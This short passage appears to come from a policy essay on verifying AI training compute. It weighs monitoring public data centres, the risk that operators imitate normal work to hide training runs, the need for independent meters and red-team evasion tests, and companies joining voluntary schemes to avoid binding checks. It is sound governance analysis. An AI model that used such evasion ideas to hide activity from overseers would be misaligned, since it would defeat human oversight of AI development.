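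Public centres would be the easiest to monitor because they have the least reason to cheat, but their data could not show how well a company or a state might hide a training run. Published examples of normal work could also help an operator imitate it. The later stages would therefore need independent meters and genuine attempts at evasion, even if the first stage relied on the chips' own readings. Companies might also join a voluntary scheme to appear cooperative and then argue that binding checks were unnecessary.
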